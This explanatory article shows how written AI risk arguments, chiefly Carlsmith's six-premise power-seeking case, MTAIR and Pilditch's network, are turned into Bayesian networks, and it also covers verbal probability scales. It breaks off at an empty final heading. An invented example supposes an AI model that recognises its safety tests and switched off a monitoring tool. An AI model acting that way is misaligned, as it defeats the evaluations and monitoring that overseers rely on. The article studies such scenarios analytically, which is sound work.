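# Turning written AI forecasts and risk arguments into probabilistic models

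## What it means to encode a written argument

People who think about the future of artificial intelligence mostly publish their conclusions as prose. A report may spend dozens of pages arguing that very capable systems will probably arrive within a few decades, or that humans could lose control of them, and a reader who wants to check the reasoning has to keep all of it in mind at once. Several projects have tried to help by turning such texts into formal models. In these models, each claim becomes a variable, arrows show which claims bear on which others, and probabilities express the author's confidence. This translation is called encoding, and the person or program that does it is the encoder.

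Encoding a written argument as a probabilistic model lets anyone change one number and see how it affects the conclusion. But the translation takes judgement at nearly every step, and the model can depart from its source without anyone noticing, since few people who use the model will read the source. The main question about an encoded argument is therefore whether it still expresses what its author meant.

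### Six premises and a product

Encoders have worked most on *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He examines the worry that AI systems might take power from humans and keep it. By existential catastrophe, he means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He focuses on what he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power (research, strategy, engineering, persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain by having power over people.

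His argument has six premises, all with the deadline 2070:

1. It "will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems".
2. "There will be strong incentives to build APS systems."
3. APS systems that are "practically PS-aligned" will be "much harder to develop" than ones that would be practically PS-misaligned but still look attractive enough to deploy. (PS stands for power-seeking. A practically PS-aligned system does not seek power in unintended ways in the situations it really meets.)
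4. Some deployed systems will meet inputs "where they seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways", with damage of, say, more than $1 trillion in total.
5. Some of that power-seeking will grow to the point of "permanently disempowering ~all of humanity".
6. "This will constitute an existential catastrophe."

From the second premise on, Carlsmith adds a vertical bar, meaning "given that", and the numbers of the earlier premises. His 40 per cent for premise 5, for instance, is his confidence in it assuming premises 1 to 4 have all come true.

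| Premise | Probability, given all earlier premises | Running product | Share of futures in which the argument first fails here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 0.65 | 0.650 | 35.0% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 0.80 | 0.520 | 13.0% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 0.40 | 0.208 | 31.2% |
| 4. High-impact power-seeking | 0.65 | 0.135 | 7.3% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 0.40 | 0.054 | 8.1% |
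| 6. Existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.3% |

The first multiplication, 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52, gives the chance that the systems become feasible and that people have strong reasons to build them. Multiplying by 0.40 lowers this to 0.208, and the remaining three steps lower it to 0.051, which Carlsmith rounds to 5 per cent. The last column, which he does not print, subtracts each running product from the one above it and shows which premises accounted for most of his optimism in 2021. In about a third of futures, nobody can build the systems by 2070. In nearly another third, people can build them and want to, but safe ones are not much harder to make than dangerous ones. The argument fails at one of the last three premises, which sound the most dramatic, in only about 16 per cent of futures.

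In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. He gave no new figures for the six premises, and many different sets of figures would produce the new total. He could have raised premise 3 alone from 0.40 to 0.78, for example, or raised premises 3 and 5 to 0.56 each, which would be quite a different change of mind. A model built from the 2021 figures is therefore out of date, and the note doesn't give an encoder enough information to update it. In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2023), Carlsmith again put the risk above 10 per cent, but there he was estimating the chance that he lives to see humans permanently disempowered. This differs slightly from the old claim, because the deadline is now his lifetime and premise 6 is no longer included.

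### Conditional and marginal probability

In models like these, a variable is a question with a fixed set of possible answers. Each of Carlsmith's premises becomes a variable with two answers, true and false. A conditional probability is the probability of an answer assuming particular answers to certain other questions, and all of his figures after the first are conditional. A marginal probability is the probability of an answer without any such assumption.

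A premise's conditional probability can be much higher than the probability that it and all the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith gives premise 5 a 40 per cent chance if premises 1 to 4 are true, but multiplying his figures for premises 1 to 5 gives a 5.4 per cent chance that all five are true. Someone who quotes him as giving AI a 40 per cent chance of disempowering humanity by 2070 overstates his estimate more than sevenfold. This mistake is easy to make when the conditions are left out. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad restates the six premises as unconditional claims and says so in a footnote. This seems harmless when discussing whether each premise is true. But Carlsmith's percentages apply to the conditional versions, so an encoder who combined them with Thorstad's restated premises would get a badly wrong model.

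### The Bayesian network

A common formal model for such arguments is the Bayesian network, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed as a language for reasoning under uncertainty. It represents each variable as a node in a graph. Arrows run from a variable to those that directly depend on it, and no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. The variables with arrows into a given variable are its parents. Each variable also has a conditional probability table, which lists the probabilities of its values for every combination of its parents' values.

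*Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter on a project to automate the encoding of AI risk arguments (AMTAIR), uses the textbook example of a garden. Rain and a sprinkler can each wet the grass, and whether the sprinkler runs depends on the rain. The chance of rain is 0.2. Wet grass has two parents, rain and the sprinkler, so its probability table has four rows: 0.99 with both, 0.80 with rain alone, 0.90 with the sprinkler alone, and 0.01 with neither.

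The graph and the tables together fix the probability of every possible state of the garden, by a rule that mathematicians call the factorisation of the joint distribution:

P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × P(X₂ | parents of X₂) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

The probability of each state is found by taking each variable's entry from its own table, in the row that matches its parents, and multiplying these entries together. In this example, the sprinkler runs on 40 per cent of dry days and 1 per cent of rainy ones. Adding up the probabilities of all the states in which the grass is wet gives a marginal probability of about 0.45. States with rain account for 0.16 of that 0.45, so a person who sees wet grass should raise the probability of rain from 0.20 to about 0.35.

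If every earlier premise is a parent of every later one, the rule applied to Carlsmith's argument simply gives his product. The tables, though, ask for more than the product does. Here is the one for premise 3, leaving the later premises aside:

| Systems feasible? | Strong incentives? | Probability that alignment is much harder | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.40 | Carlsmith states it |
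| yes | no | 0.15 | arithmetic on his figures |
| no | yes | none | |
| no | no | none | |

The 0.15 follows from a figure in an appendix, where Carlsmith restates his argument with three premises. There he gives the alignment premise 35 per cent, because it no longer assumes strong incentives. That 35 per cent has to be an average over worlds with and without those incentives, weighted by his 80 and 20 per cent. So 0.35 = 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × *x*, and *x* is 0.15. This result is sensitive to rounding in Carlsmith's figures, which come in steps of five points. If his 35 stands for anything between 32.5 and 37.5, *x* could be anything from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. The last two rows cover worlds where nobody can build the systems, and it is unclear what the premise would even mean there.

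### What the encoder has to decide

Encoders have to choose the variables, the links between them and the numbers, and decide how to handle values the text doesn't give. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, observes that the structural choices come before any number and are hard to revisit.

The choice of variables changes what the probabilities mean. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) compares its own claims with Carlsmith's premises and warns that the two lists are not identical. It claims that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals. This claim is easier to satisfy than Carlsmith's premise 4 because it has no trillion-dollar threshold, so his 65 per cent cannot be applied to it directly. Carlsmith's own wording also varies.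 Premise 2 concerns incentives to "build and deploy" in his introduction, but only incentives to build in the chapter that gives the probabilities. It is probably safest to copy the wording that appears beside the probability.

People disagree about how finely to divide an argument. The forecaster Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, objected that Carlsmith's division may push readers towards estimates that are too low, because it leads them to consider how the world might avoid a catastrophe and not how it might reach a state where one is very unlikely. Carlsmith replied to a related worry, in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that leaving a claim whole can hide how many separate things must be true. His three-premise version multiplies 0.65, 0.35 and 0.20 to get about 4.6 per cent, close to the result of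 his original six-step version. He acknowledges that this is weak reassurance, because he was already used to thinking in six steps.

The links are harder to get right than the product suggests. A tidy encoder might draw a simple chain in which each premise depends only on the one before it. Such a graph asserts that once premise 3 is settled, incentives have no further bearing on premise 4. Carlsmith's explanation of premise 4 contradicts this: he expects some people to deploy misaligned systems partly because of the incentives in premise 2. The chain would still print 5.1 per cent, so the mistake would not show in the answer. (How strongly the premises hang together is a large problem of its own.)

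Carlsmith supplies probabilities for his premises but asks readers to hold them very lightly. When he used low and high estimates for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and he says his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. An encoder who enters only 0.40 leaves out how tentatively the author held that figure.

The encoder must also fill in probabilities that the text doesn't give. If each premise has every earlier premise as a parent, the six tables have 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 rows, or 63 in all. Jackson and colleagues count this exponential growth among the main limitations of Bayesian networks. Carlsmith supplies six of the 63 numbers and, with the arithmetic above, a seventh. Filling the other 56 with zeros, on the grounds that the argument fails once a premise fails, would exclude cases that Carlsmith allows for, even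 though every figure taken from the text is correct. He calls his result a lower bound, and would add "maybe" a percentage point or two for cases where somebody deploys a misaligned system by accident, or builds one out of scientific curiosity with no strong incentive.

### Extraction and elicitation

Extraction means taking structure or numbers from a text. Elicitation means asking people for their judgement, and it is the usual way to fill gaps in the text. The six figures in Carlsmith's closing chapter are extractions. If an encoder asks Carlsmith or any other expert how likely premise 4 would be in a world without strong incentives, the answer is an elicitation. Jackson and colleagues note that expert judgement takes a lot of time to collect, is prone to bias and usually needs an experienced facilitator.

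The boundary is not perfectly sharp. The 0.15 is not in the text, but it follows from figures that are. Carlsmith's later summary raises a different problem because it describes the feasibility of powerful AI agents as "more likely than not", which on its own could mean any probability above one half. In practice, the encoder mainly needs to record where each number came from. A network with seven figures from Carlsmith and 56 from other people may be good work, but it would be odd to call it Carlsmith's argument.

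### Faithfulness and accuracy

A model is faithful to the extent that it matches its source, which is different from being accurate about the world. If its purpose is to show what the author thinks, it should reproduce even a bad argument exactly. If an encoder thinks Carlsmith's 65 per cent for premise 1 is too low and enters 90 without saying so, the model may end up closer to the truth, but readers will credit Carlsmith with an opinion he did not express.

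*Context and Theoretical Foundations* cites an earlier model from the MTAIR (Modelling Transformative AI Risk) project and lists Carlsmith's probabilities as 0.80, 0.95, 0.40, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.65. The chapter gives the overall risk as about 0.05, but those six numbers multiply to 0.064. Its first premise is the development of transformative AI this century, whereas Carlsmith's is the feasibility of APS systems by 2070. The third and fourth numbers match his but are attached to different claims. Someone who checked only the total would find 5 per cent in both places and conclude that the copy was accurate, so checking faithfulness requires comparing each claim with the source.

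### Why people encode at all

Carlsmith gave numbers because he thought they would make for more productive disagreement than a phrase such as "significant risk". The probabilities of the individual premises help with this more than the total does. Suppose one reader accepts all his figures except premise 3, which she puts at 0.80. Her total is 10.3 per cent, and she and Carlsmith know that premise 3 is what they need to argue about. A second reader changes premise 1 to 0.95 and premise 3 to 0.27. His total is 5.1 per cent, the same as Carlsmith's, so the totals alone would not show that they disagree about both premises.

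A model also shows which inputs are most worth arguing about. Certainty about premise 6 would raise the total only from 5.1 to 5.4 per cent, while certainty about premise 3 would raise it to 12.8 per cent. Jackson and colleagues, who focus mainly on the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and weapons development, give similar reasons for modelling risk. They add that building a model clarifies assumptions and exposes missing evidence before anyone enters any numbers.

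The remaining reason to encode an argument is that the model can be updated. If someone builds an APS system, premise 1 becomes certain, and dividing 0.0514 by 0.65 gives a new total of 7.9 per cent. The calculation is quick, but the result may well be wrong. Carlsmith's hope about premise 3 rested partly on the fact that "50 years is a long time to make progress" on controlling what such systems aim at. If the systems arrived decades early, that reason would weaken and his 40 per cent ought to rise. A model with no variable for the date of arrival would leave it at 40.

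## From an argument to a graph

While drawing the graph, an encoder decides whether the model will include a date of arrival. Many encoders start from an argument map, a diagram of which statements support or attack which others, because it stays close to the way people write. The finished model is more often a Bayesian network. The two diagrams look similar, but their arrows mean different things, so an encoder who copies the map's arrows directly into the network will usually get a wrong model.

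### Support, rebuttal and undercutting

In an argument map, each box holds a statement, and an arrow from one box to another usually means that the first is a reason to believe the second. Statements can also attack. A rebuttal is a reason to think that a claim is false. An undercutting attack targets the step from a reason to a claim and leaves open whether the claim is true. Suppose a witness testifies that she saw the suspect at the scene. Someone who places the suspect in another town rebuts the claim that he was there. Her optician, who knows that she can't recognise a face across a street, only undercuts the step from her testimony to the claim. (People can draw such maps by hand or type them in ArgDown, a plain-text notation that software turns into diagrams.)

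An arrow in a Bayesian network marks probabilistic dependence. There is no separate arrow for attacks, and only the probability tables show whether one variable makes another more or less likely. Encoders often draw arrows from causes to effects because this makes the tables easier to fill in, but the mathematics doesn't require it. Bex and Renooij point out in *From Arguments to Constraints on a Bayesian Network* that an arrow has meaning only in combination with the others. Together, the arrows determine which variables are independent of which, so leaving one out is also an assumption about the world.

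### One paragraph, drawn both ways

Here is a short invented argument about an AI model, where "aligned" means that the model doesn't pursue goals its developers never intended:

> The new model is aligned, because it passed all the laboratory's safety tests. But it may have recognised that they were tests. And last month it switched off a monitoring tool during a routine job.

| Statement | In the argument map | In the Bayesian network |
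|---|---|---|
| The model passed its tests | supports "aligned" | arrow from Aligned to Passed |
| It recognised the tests | undercuts the step from "passed" to "aligned" | arrow from Recognised to Passed |
| It switched off a monitor | rebuts "aligned" | arrow from Aligned to Switched off |

Everything in the map leads towards the claim that the model is aligned, but no arrow in the network points to that claim, because a model's goals affect how it behaves in tests and passing a test doesn't give it good goals. If the encoder kept the map's directions, Aligned would have three parents, and the graph would imply that test results are independent of whether the model switches off monitors. That is implausible if both depend on what the model is trying to do.

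Suppose the model has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned and, independently, a 30 per cent chance of recognising the tests. An aligned model passes 95 per cent of the time, as does a misaligned model that recognises the tests. A misaligned model that doesn't recognise them passes 20 per cent of the time. Aligned models switch off a monitor in 5 per cent of cases, and misaligned models in 25 per cent.

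The chance that the model is aligned and passes is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. The chance that it is misaligned and passes is 0.5 × (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.20) = 0.2125. Dividing 0.475 by the sum of the two gives 0.69, the probability that a model which passed is aligned. The other results come out the same way:

| What is known | Probability that the model is aligned |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 |
| It passed | 0.69 |
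| It passed, and it recognised the tests | 0.50 |
| It passed, and it did not recognise the tests | 0.83 |
| It passed, and it switched off a monitor | 0.31 |

The model could have passed the tests because its goals are good or because it recognised that it was being tested. The pass makes both explanations more likely (recognition rises from 0.30 to 0.41). Once someone confirms that the model recognised the tests, that is enough to explain the pass, and the probability of alignment falls back. Statisticians call this explaining away. It happens even though the two explanations were independent before the pass was observed and no arrow joins them.

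The undercutting attack returns the probability to 0.50, because a pass provides no evidence about a model that knows it is being tested. The rebuttal lowers it well below 0.50. The undercutting attack cancels the evidence completely only because of the assumed pass rates. If misaligned models that recognise a test passed 60 per cent of the time, the probability would fall only to 0.61, but the argument map would be the same.

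### What the map leaves open

The paragraph about the model gives none of these figures, including the 50% starting probability. Drawing the graph also requires knowledge that isn't in the map. Bex and Renooij give the example that people argue both from fire to smoke, which is from cause to effect, and from smoke to fire. A map shows both as a reason supporting a claim, so the encoder has to know that fire causes smoke to choose the direction of the arrow.

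Missing arrows are a bigger problem. The lack of an arrow between two statements represents an independence assumption in a network, but in an argument map it may only mean that the author never connected them. A map of Carlsmith's case for AI risk would show six premises jointly supporting a conclusion, with no arrows between the premises. Anyone who treated the premises as independent when converting the map to a network would drop the conditions on five of Carlsmith's six probabilities.

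Several networks can be equally right. If Passed and Aligned were the only variables, the encoder could point the arrow from Passed to Aligned, give Aligned a probability of 0.69 after a pass and 0.08 after a failure, and get the same predictions. There are fewer options once Recognised is included as a separate cause of Passed, because reversing either arrow would then require adding another to keep the predictions the same.

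### Arguments as constraints on a network

Bex and Renooij therefore derive constraints that any acceptable network for an argument must meet, and many networks may meet them. They illustrate this with a burglary. A suspect's shoes match footprints near the scene, but the forensic laboratory may have mixed up its samples. A witness confirms that he had a motive. The case against him also assumes that he had an opportunity, which he denies.

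Their structural constraints are roughly these. Each claim needs a variable whose two values are the claim and its denial. When the argument moves from a reason to a conclusion, learning about one must be able to change the probability of the other, given the evidence already in hand. The same must hold between an undercutting statement and both the reason and the conclusion of the step it attacks.

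They then imagine that a modeller with little knowledge of the case has drawn a network, and check it against a judge's argument. The network fails because it has no variables for opportunity or the suspect's denial. It has an extra variable for the reliability of the witness, which is allowed. It also has a flaw that few people would notice by looking at the graph. The laboratory mix-up and the footprints are connected only through the forensic match, and the arrows run so that observing the match cuts the connection. Learning of a mix-up could then never change anyone's confidence that the footprints came from the suspect's shoes, although this was the judge's whole reason for mentioning it.

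The same constraints can guide the construction of a new network, by a rule of thumb with five steps:

1. Make a variable for each claim.
2. Draw a plain line between every two variables that must be able to influence each other.
3. For each undercutting attack, delete the line between the undercutting statement and the conclusion, and draw arrows from both of them into the reason.
4. Point the remaining lines from cause to effect where that makes sense, and either way where it doesn't.
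5. Check that the graph has no cycles and that the required influences have survived, and repair it with the help of someone who knows the subject.

For the paragraph about safety tests, these steps produce the network described above.

Constraints on the numbers are more contentious. If a conclusion follows strictly from its premises, its probability given those premises is 1. For ordinary, fallible reasons, Bex and Renooij require only that the conclusion have some chance of being true, which they admit is weak. One alternative is to require that the reason make the conclusion more likely than not. Another is to require that it raise the conclusion's probability. In the garden example, wet grass raises the probability of rain from 0.20 to 0.35, which meets the second of these requirements but not the first.

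For undercutting, they require that the attack lower the probability of the conclusion. They also mention a stronger version, in which the probability drops to zero because an undercutting argument always defeats its target. The stronger version seems a poor fit for most writing about AI, because it would make any model that recognises its tests certainly misaligned, when the paragraph's author only questioned what the tests had shown.

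Later work by some of the same researchers automates more of the process. *Exploiting Causality in Constructing Bayesian Network Graphs from Legal Arguments*, by Wieten, Bex and colleagues, builds the graph automatically from causal information in the argument. A follow-up, *Information graphs and their use for Bayesian network graph construction* (2021), identifies assumptions under which a program can construct an initial graph with no human help. Mechanical conversion is therefore possible when the argument already has the necessary labels. A forecast written as prose lacks them, so somebody has to decide whether "compute is getting cheaper, so AI will advance" cites a cause or a symptom.

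The process can also run in reverse, from a graph to arguments. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) describes an algorithm that takes a network, some evidence and a target claim, and lists the arguments that lead from the evidence to the claim. An encoder could compare that list with the original text, but the paper says it isn't yet clear whether the extracted arguments accurately represent the network's reasoning.

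### Reusable fragments from legal evidence

Legal arguments repeat the same few patterns, so encoders can save work by reusing a small network for each pattern. *A General Structure for Legal Arguments About Evidence Using Bayesian Networks* (Fenton, Neil and Lagnado, 2012) provides a set of these networks, called idioms. The simplest has an arrow from a hypothesis to a piece of evidence. Another adds the accuracy of the evidence as a second parent, so that a witness's statement depends both on what happened and on how reliable the witness is. The safety test has the same structure, with the model's failure to recognise the test in place of the witness's reliability. Other idioms cover motive, opportunity and alibis.

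The simple evidence idiom assumes that pieces of evidence are independent once the hypothesis is settled, so the encoder can multiply their strengths. A pass is 2.24 times as likely from an aligned model as from a misaligned one, and switching off a monitor is 0.2 times as likely. The product is 0.45, which turns even odds into the 31 per cent probability of alignment in the table. Multiplying in a second batch of safety tests written by the same team would overstate the evidence, because a model that recognised the first batch would probably recognise the second as well.

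Fenton, Neil and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case using Bayesian Networks*, applied the method to a Dutch murder case, so it can be used on more than classroom examples. But the fragments only help once both sides agree on the variables. Neil, Fenton and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling competing legal arguments using Bayesian model comparison and averaging*, observe that combining competing arguments in a single model means assuming they don't contradict each other. They instead compare and average separate models of the arguments. Writers on AI risk often disagree about the variables too, so they face the same difficulty.

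### Choosing the variables

Before MTAIR, AI safety researchers Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published a diagram of disputed claims about AI alignment in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), to help researchers find out where they disagreed. The diagram shows claims as boxes and connects them to the problems, scenarios and research approaches that they favour or count against. Its arrows stand for "flows of evidence or soft relations", and Cottier and Shah warn readers not to follow them blindly. The diagram has no probabilities, but it illustrates well the choices involved in turning an argument into a graph.

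A modeler has to decide whether two similar terms should share a variable. Cottier and Shah define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks, and they note that it needn't be an agent. Carlsmith's APS systems make and carry out plans by definition. Merging the two would assume an answer to one of the main questions in the diagram, whether the first AGI will behave like a single goal-directed agent. It probably makes sense to merge two terms only if no plausible future would make one true and the other false. But if an author uses two phrases for one idea, giving each its own variable may count the same evidence twice.

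Other claims need to be split. Cottier and Shah divide the often debated claim that AI progress will be sudden into two boxes, one for a jump up to AGI and one for a jump after it. A new algorithm might cause the first jump, while the second would most likely come from AI systems improving themselves. They note that published work hadn't made this distinction very clear. An encoder who splits the claim this way will find older texts that discuss a "fast takeoff" without giving a probability for either half.

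Arguments also rest on unstated premises. Cottier and Shah deliberately left out important ideas that seemed uncontroversial among AI safety researchers, such as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal. This keeps the diagram readable for its intended audience, but an outsider who doubts the thesis has no variable for that doubt and would have to distort some other number to express it. Some unstated premises don't need their own variable. The argument about safety tests depends on the premise that misaligned models usually fail them, which the network represents as the 20 per cent in the table for Passed.

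Feedback loops are also a problem because a Bayesian network can't contain a cycle. Cottier and Shah describe a loop in which anyone who proposes to make AGI safe by building on current machine learning should believe that current methods can reach AGI, and each workable proposal is evidence that they can. This loop needs only one arrow, from the claim about current methods to the existence of workable proposals, because evidence about either one changes the probability of the other.

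Loops of causes are harder to represent. If better AI speeds up AI research, and faster research produces better AI, the usual solution is to date each variable. Capability in 2027 then affects the speed of research in 2028, which affects capability in 2029, so the loop becomes a chain. This requires a new copy of the variables for every period. An encoder who finds that impractical can drop one of the arrows, but should say so, because the loop may have been the author's main point.

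Cottier and Shah also had to limit the number of arrows. A reader asked why one ran from goal-directed AI to humans being economically outcompeted, and suggested a different target for it. The author who replied had not written down the reason in detail and had to reconstruct it a few months later. The author added that the suggested arrow might also make sense, but that the connection wasn't strong enough for the diagram's "clutter budget". Omitting weaker connections is reasonable in a diagram, but it means that an encoder can't take a missing arrow there as a sign of independence.

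### MTAIR

In 2021, the MTAIR project, led by Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander, set out to expand this diagram and eventually turn it into a model that calculates. The team drew the structure mainly from a literature review and its own understanding, with feedback from outside researchers, and different members wrote different parts. Because the variables come from a whole literature rather than one author's text, no single person can say whether the map expresses what they meant, which makes its faithfulness harder to check.

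The project used the modelling program Analytica, in which one box can contain a whole smaller graph, called a module. The main modules run roughly in this order:

| Part of the map | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Analogies and general priors | What human evolution and similar cases suggest about machine intelligence |
| Paths to high-level machine intelligence | Hardware, AI progress, neuroscience and races between developers |
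| Takeoff and discontinuities | Whether progress jumps, and whether AI systems improve themselves |
| Learned optimisation | Whether training produces systems that pursue objectives of their own |
| Safety agendas | Whether particular research programmes would prevent misalignment |
| Failure modes | Takeover by a misaligned system, or a gradual loss of control |

*Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* explains that the last row is the main output and that everything upstream exists to inform it. For example, whether advanced AI will act as an agent affects whether it will try to modify itself or design successors. That affects how likely a very fast takeoff is, and so the chance of catastrophe. In the map, people can avoid misalignment either by aligning the system beforehand or by correcting it as they go.

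MTAIR's arrows are closer to those of a Bayesian network than Cottier and Shah's were. An arrow means that information about one variable affects the probability assigned to the next, whether or not one causes the other. Small square boxes stand for AND, OR and NOT, much as in fault trees such as ASI-PATH, an earlier model of routes to a superintelligence catastrophe. The graph contains no cycles, but Analytica sometimes draws a double-headed arrow between two modules only because one displays a copy of a variable from the other. An encoder working from the picture alone could easily mistake this for a feedback loop.

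When the project published the map, most of the quantitative work was still only planned. The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes initial software that can take in probability estimates. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* reports that the team used Carlsmith's argument as one component in a demonstration. But the map came without a set of expert probabilities for its boxes.

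The team had a good reason to hold back. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* explains that researchers disagree about what some terms mean, so they would be estimating different things. One such term is "mesa-optimiser", a trained system that itself searches for ways to meet some objective. If two experts gave 30 and 70 per cent for the emergence of mesa-optimisers, they might disagree about the future or only about what the word means. The team had begun to test an exercise in which experts sort cards with such terms into groups and explain their choices, but had so far tried it only internally.

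Some uncertainties, which the team called meta-uncertainties, had no natural place in the map. They include how reliable long-term forecasting is and whether the map itself has the wrong structure. One plan was to use them to reduce confidence in the output of the rest of the model. This is sensible, but it would be difficult to estimate the probability that the map is wrong.

### Pilditch's network

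By contrast, Toby Pilditch, a specialist in modelling complex inference, built a small network and filled in every number. He wrote it as an entry for a prize on AI forecasting offered by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation, and said he was not an expert on AI. The network has 11 true-or-false variables, the last of which is an existential catastrophe caused by a misaligned AGI. He borrowed part of the structure from criminal law, with a misaligned goal as the motive, escape from human control as the opportunity, and the power to cause a catastrophe as the means. He also included the AGI's existence and people's incentive to build and deploy it.

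His results were 1.7 per cent by 2070 and 6.5 per cent by 2100. He ran the network 10,000 times for each year with varying inputs, which gave a spread of about 1.3 percentage points either side of the 2070 figure. He also coloured each conditional probability to show whether it came from logic, earlier analyses or his own judgement. More encoders should do this, because it lets readers see at once which numbers are placeholders.

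Carlsmith's figures are already conditional on all the earlier premises, so Pilditch's criticism that multiplying a chain of premises assumes a single line of causes is too strong. But Pilditch's network can make incentives depend on what people can see, which Carlsmith's product can't. Carlsmith puts incentives at 80 per cent before considering alignment. In Pilditch's network, the probability that developers want a system stays at 80 per cent if they can't recognise its dangers, but drops to 1 per cent if they recognise that it is both misaligned and uncontrollable. On his central figures, about 93 per cent of the risk comes from worlds in which the dangers are hidden. He assumed a 50 per cent probability of that happening by 2070, and this assumption would be a good one to debate.

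Pilditch's choice of variables also lowered his risk estimate. Carlsmith gives 65 per cent to his first premise, which covers systems being both possible and affordable to build. Pilditch splits this into two variables, one for a workable design and one for whether building it is feasible and affordable. He gives each of them 65 per cent, citing Carlsmith for the design and other work for the cost, and treats them as independent, so the chance that both hold is only 42 per cent. His central inputs, without the simulated spread, give a risk of about 1.6 per cent by 2070. Replacing the two variables with a single one at 65 per cent raises this to about 2.4 per cent. A good part of the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's therefore comes from giving each part of a compound claim the probability of the whole.

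Some of the variables are also labelled the wrong way round. The question for one variable is how likely the person deploying the AGI is to understand the surrounding system well enough to notice misuse, but the 40 per cent given is the probability that this person does *not* understand it. Pilditch's calculation uses the number correctly, but anyone who copied the question and the figure into another model would reverse the figure's meaning.

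## From words such as "likely" to numbers

Carlsmith and Pilditch gave their probabilities as numbers. Most authors write that something is "likely" or "a real possibility", and the encoder has to decide what number, if any, the phrase stands for. Psychologists call such phrases verbal probabilities and for more than half a century have studied how people interpret them. Their results apply to the encoder, who is also a reader, and two readers of the same word can easily differ by 20 percentage points.

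### A serious possibility

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts told their government that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official later asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65/35 in favour of an attack, but the official and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20. They had all agreed to the wording, so no single number would represent what they meant by it.

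Kent and a colleague tried to fix the problem with a chart. They began with 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but gave up because the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions and readers wouldn't have noticed them. The second version had five bands, centred on 93, 75, 50, 30 and 7 per cent, with margins of 5 to 12 points. "Likely" counted as a synonym for "probable", which meant 75 per cent, give or take about 12. (The bands leave gaps, so there is no phrase for a 15 per cent chance.)

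The chart never became official. Even colleagues who shared Kent's aims used rival scales. The people who interpreted aerial photographs used "possible" roughly where he would have put "probable", and "probable" where he would have put "almost certain". Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey for the CIA that showed general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

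### The IPCC's likelihood scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, publishes a scale of this kind with its reports. "Virtually certain" means a probability above 99 per cent, "exceptionally unlikely" means a probability below 1 per cent, and five terms fall in between.

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand the panel's scale. In the study, 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community read 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, a few of them slightly altered. For each sentence, they estimated the probability it was meant to convey, and the lowest and highest probabilities it could have been meant to convey. One group saw only the sentences. Another could open the official scale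 by clicking a button. The other two saw a numerical range printed beside each probability term, one group the official range and the other a narrower range within it.

| Term | Official meaning | Median reading, no range in the sentence | Median reading, range in the sentence | Typical width of a reader's own range, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% | 26 and 16 points |
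| likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% | 30 and 23 points |
| unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% | 29 and 21 points |
| very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% | 23 and 16 points |

Readers interpreted the terms as closer to 50 per cent than their official meanings. A quarter took "very likely" to mean less than 70 per cent. Without printed ranges, the median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", though some of those sentences contained double negatives, which may have confused people. Printing the ranges cut the share of estimates outside the official meaning from 53 to 41 per cent. Access to the scale alone helped only slightly.

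The pattern holds well beyond Illinois. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a larger survey with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 responses. In every sample, people took the IPCC's statements to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27 per cent of people read the terms as the IPCC did, and 40 per cent did when given the numbers.

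One of the panel's authors told Verma, Howgego and Padma that he saw no need for change, because policymakers from 195 countries had not seriously objected to the terms. This is weak reassurance, since Kent's colleagues had not objected to "serious possibility" either.

An encoder should look for a scale in the source and apply it exactly, because numbers chosen by intuition will probably be too close to 50 per cent. Most writing about AI risk doesn't include a scale, and it is less clear what an encoder should do in that case.

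### A fixed value, a range or a distribution

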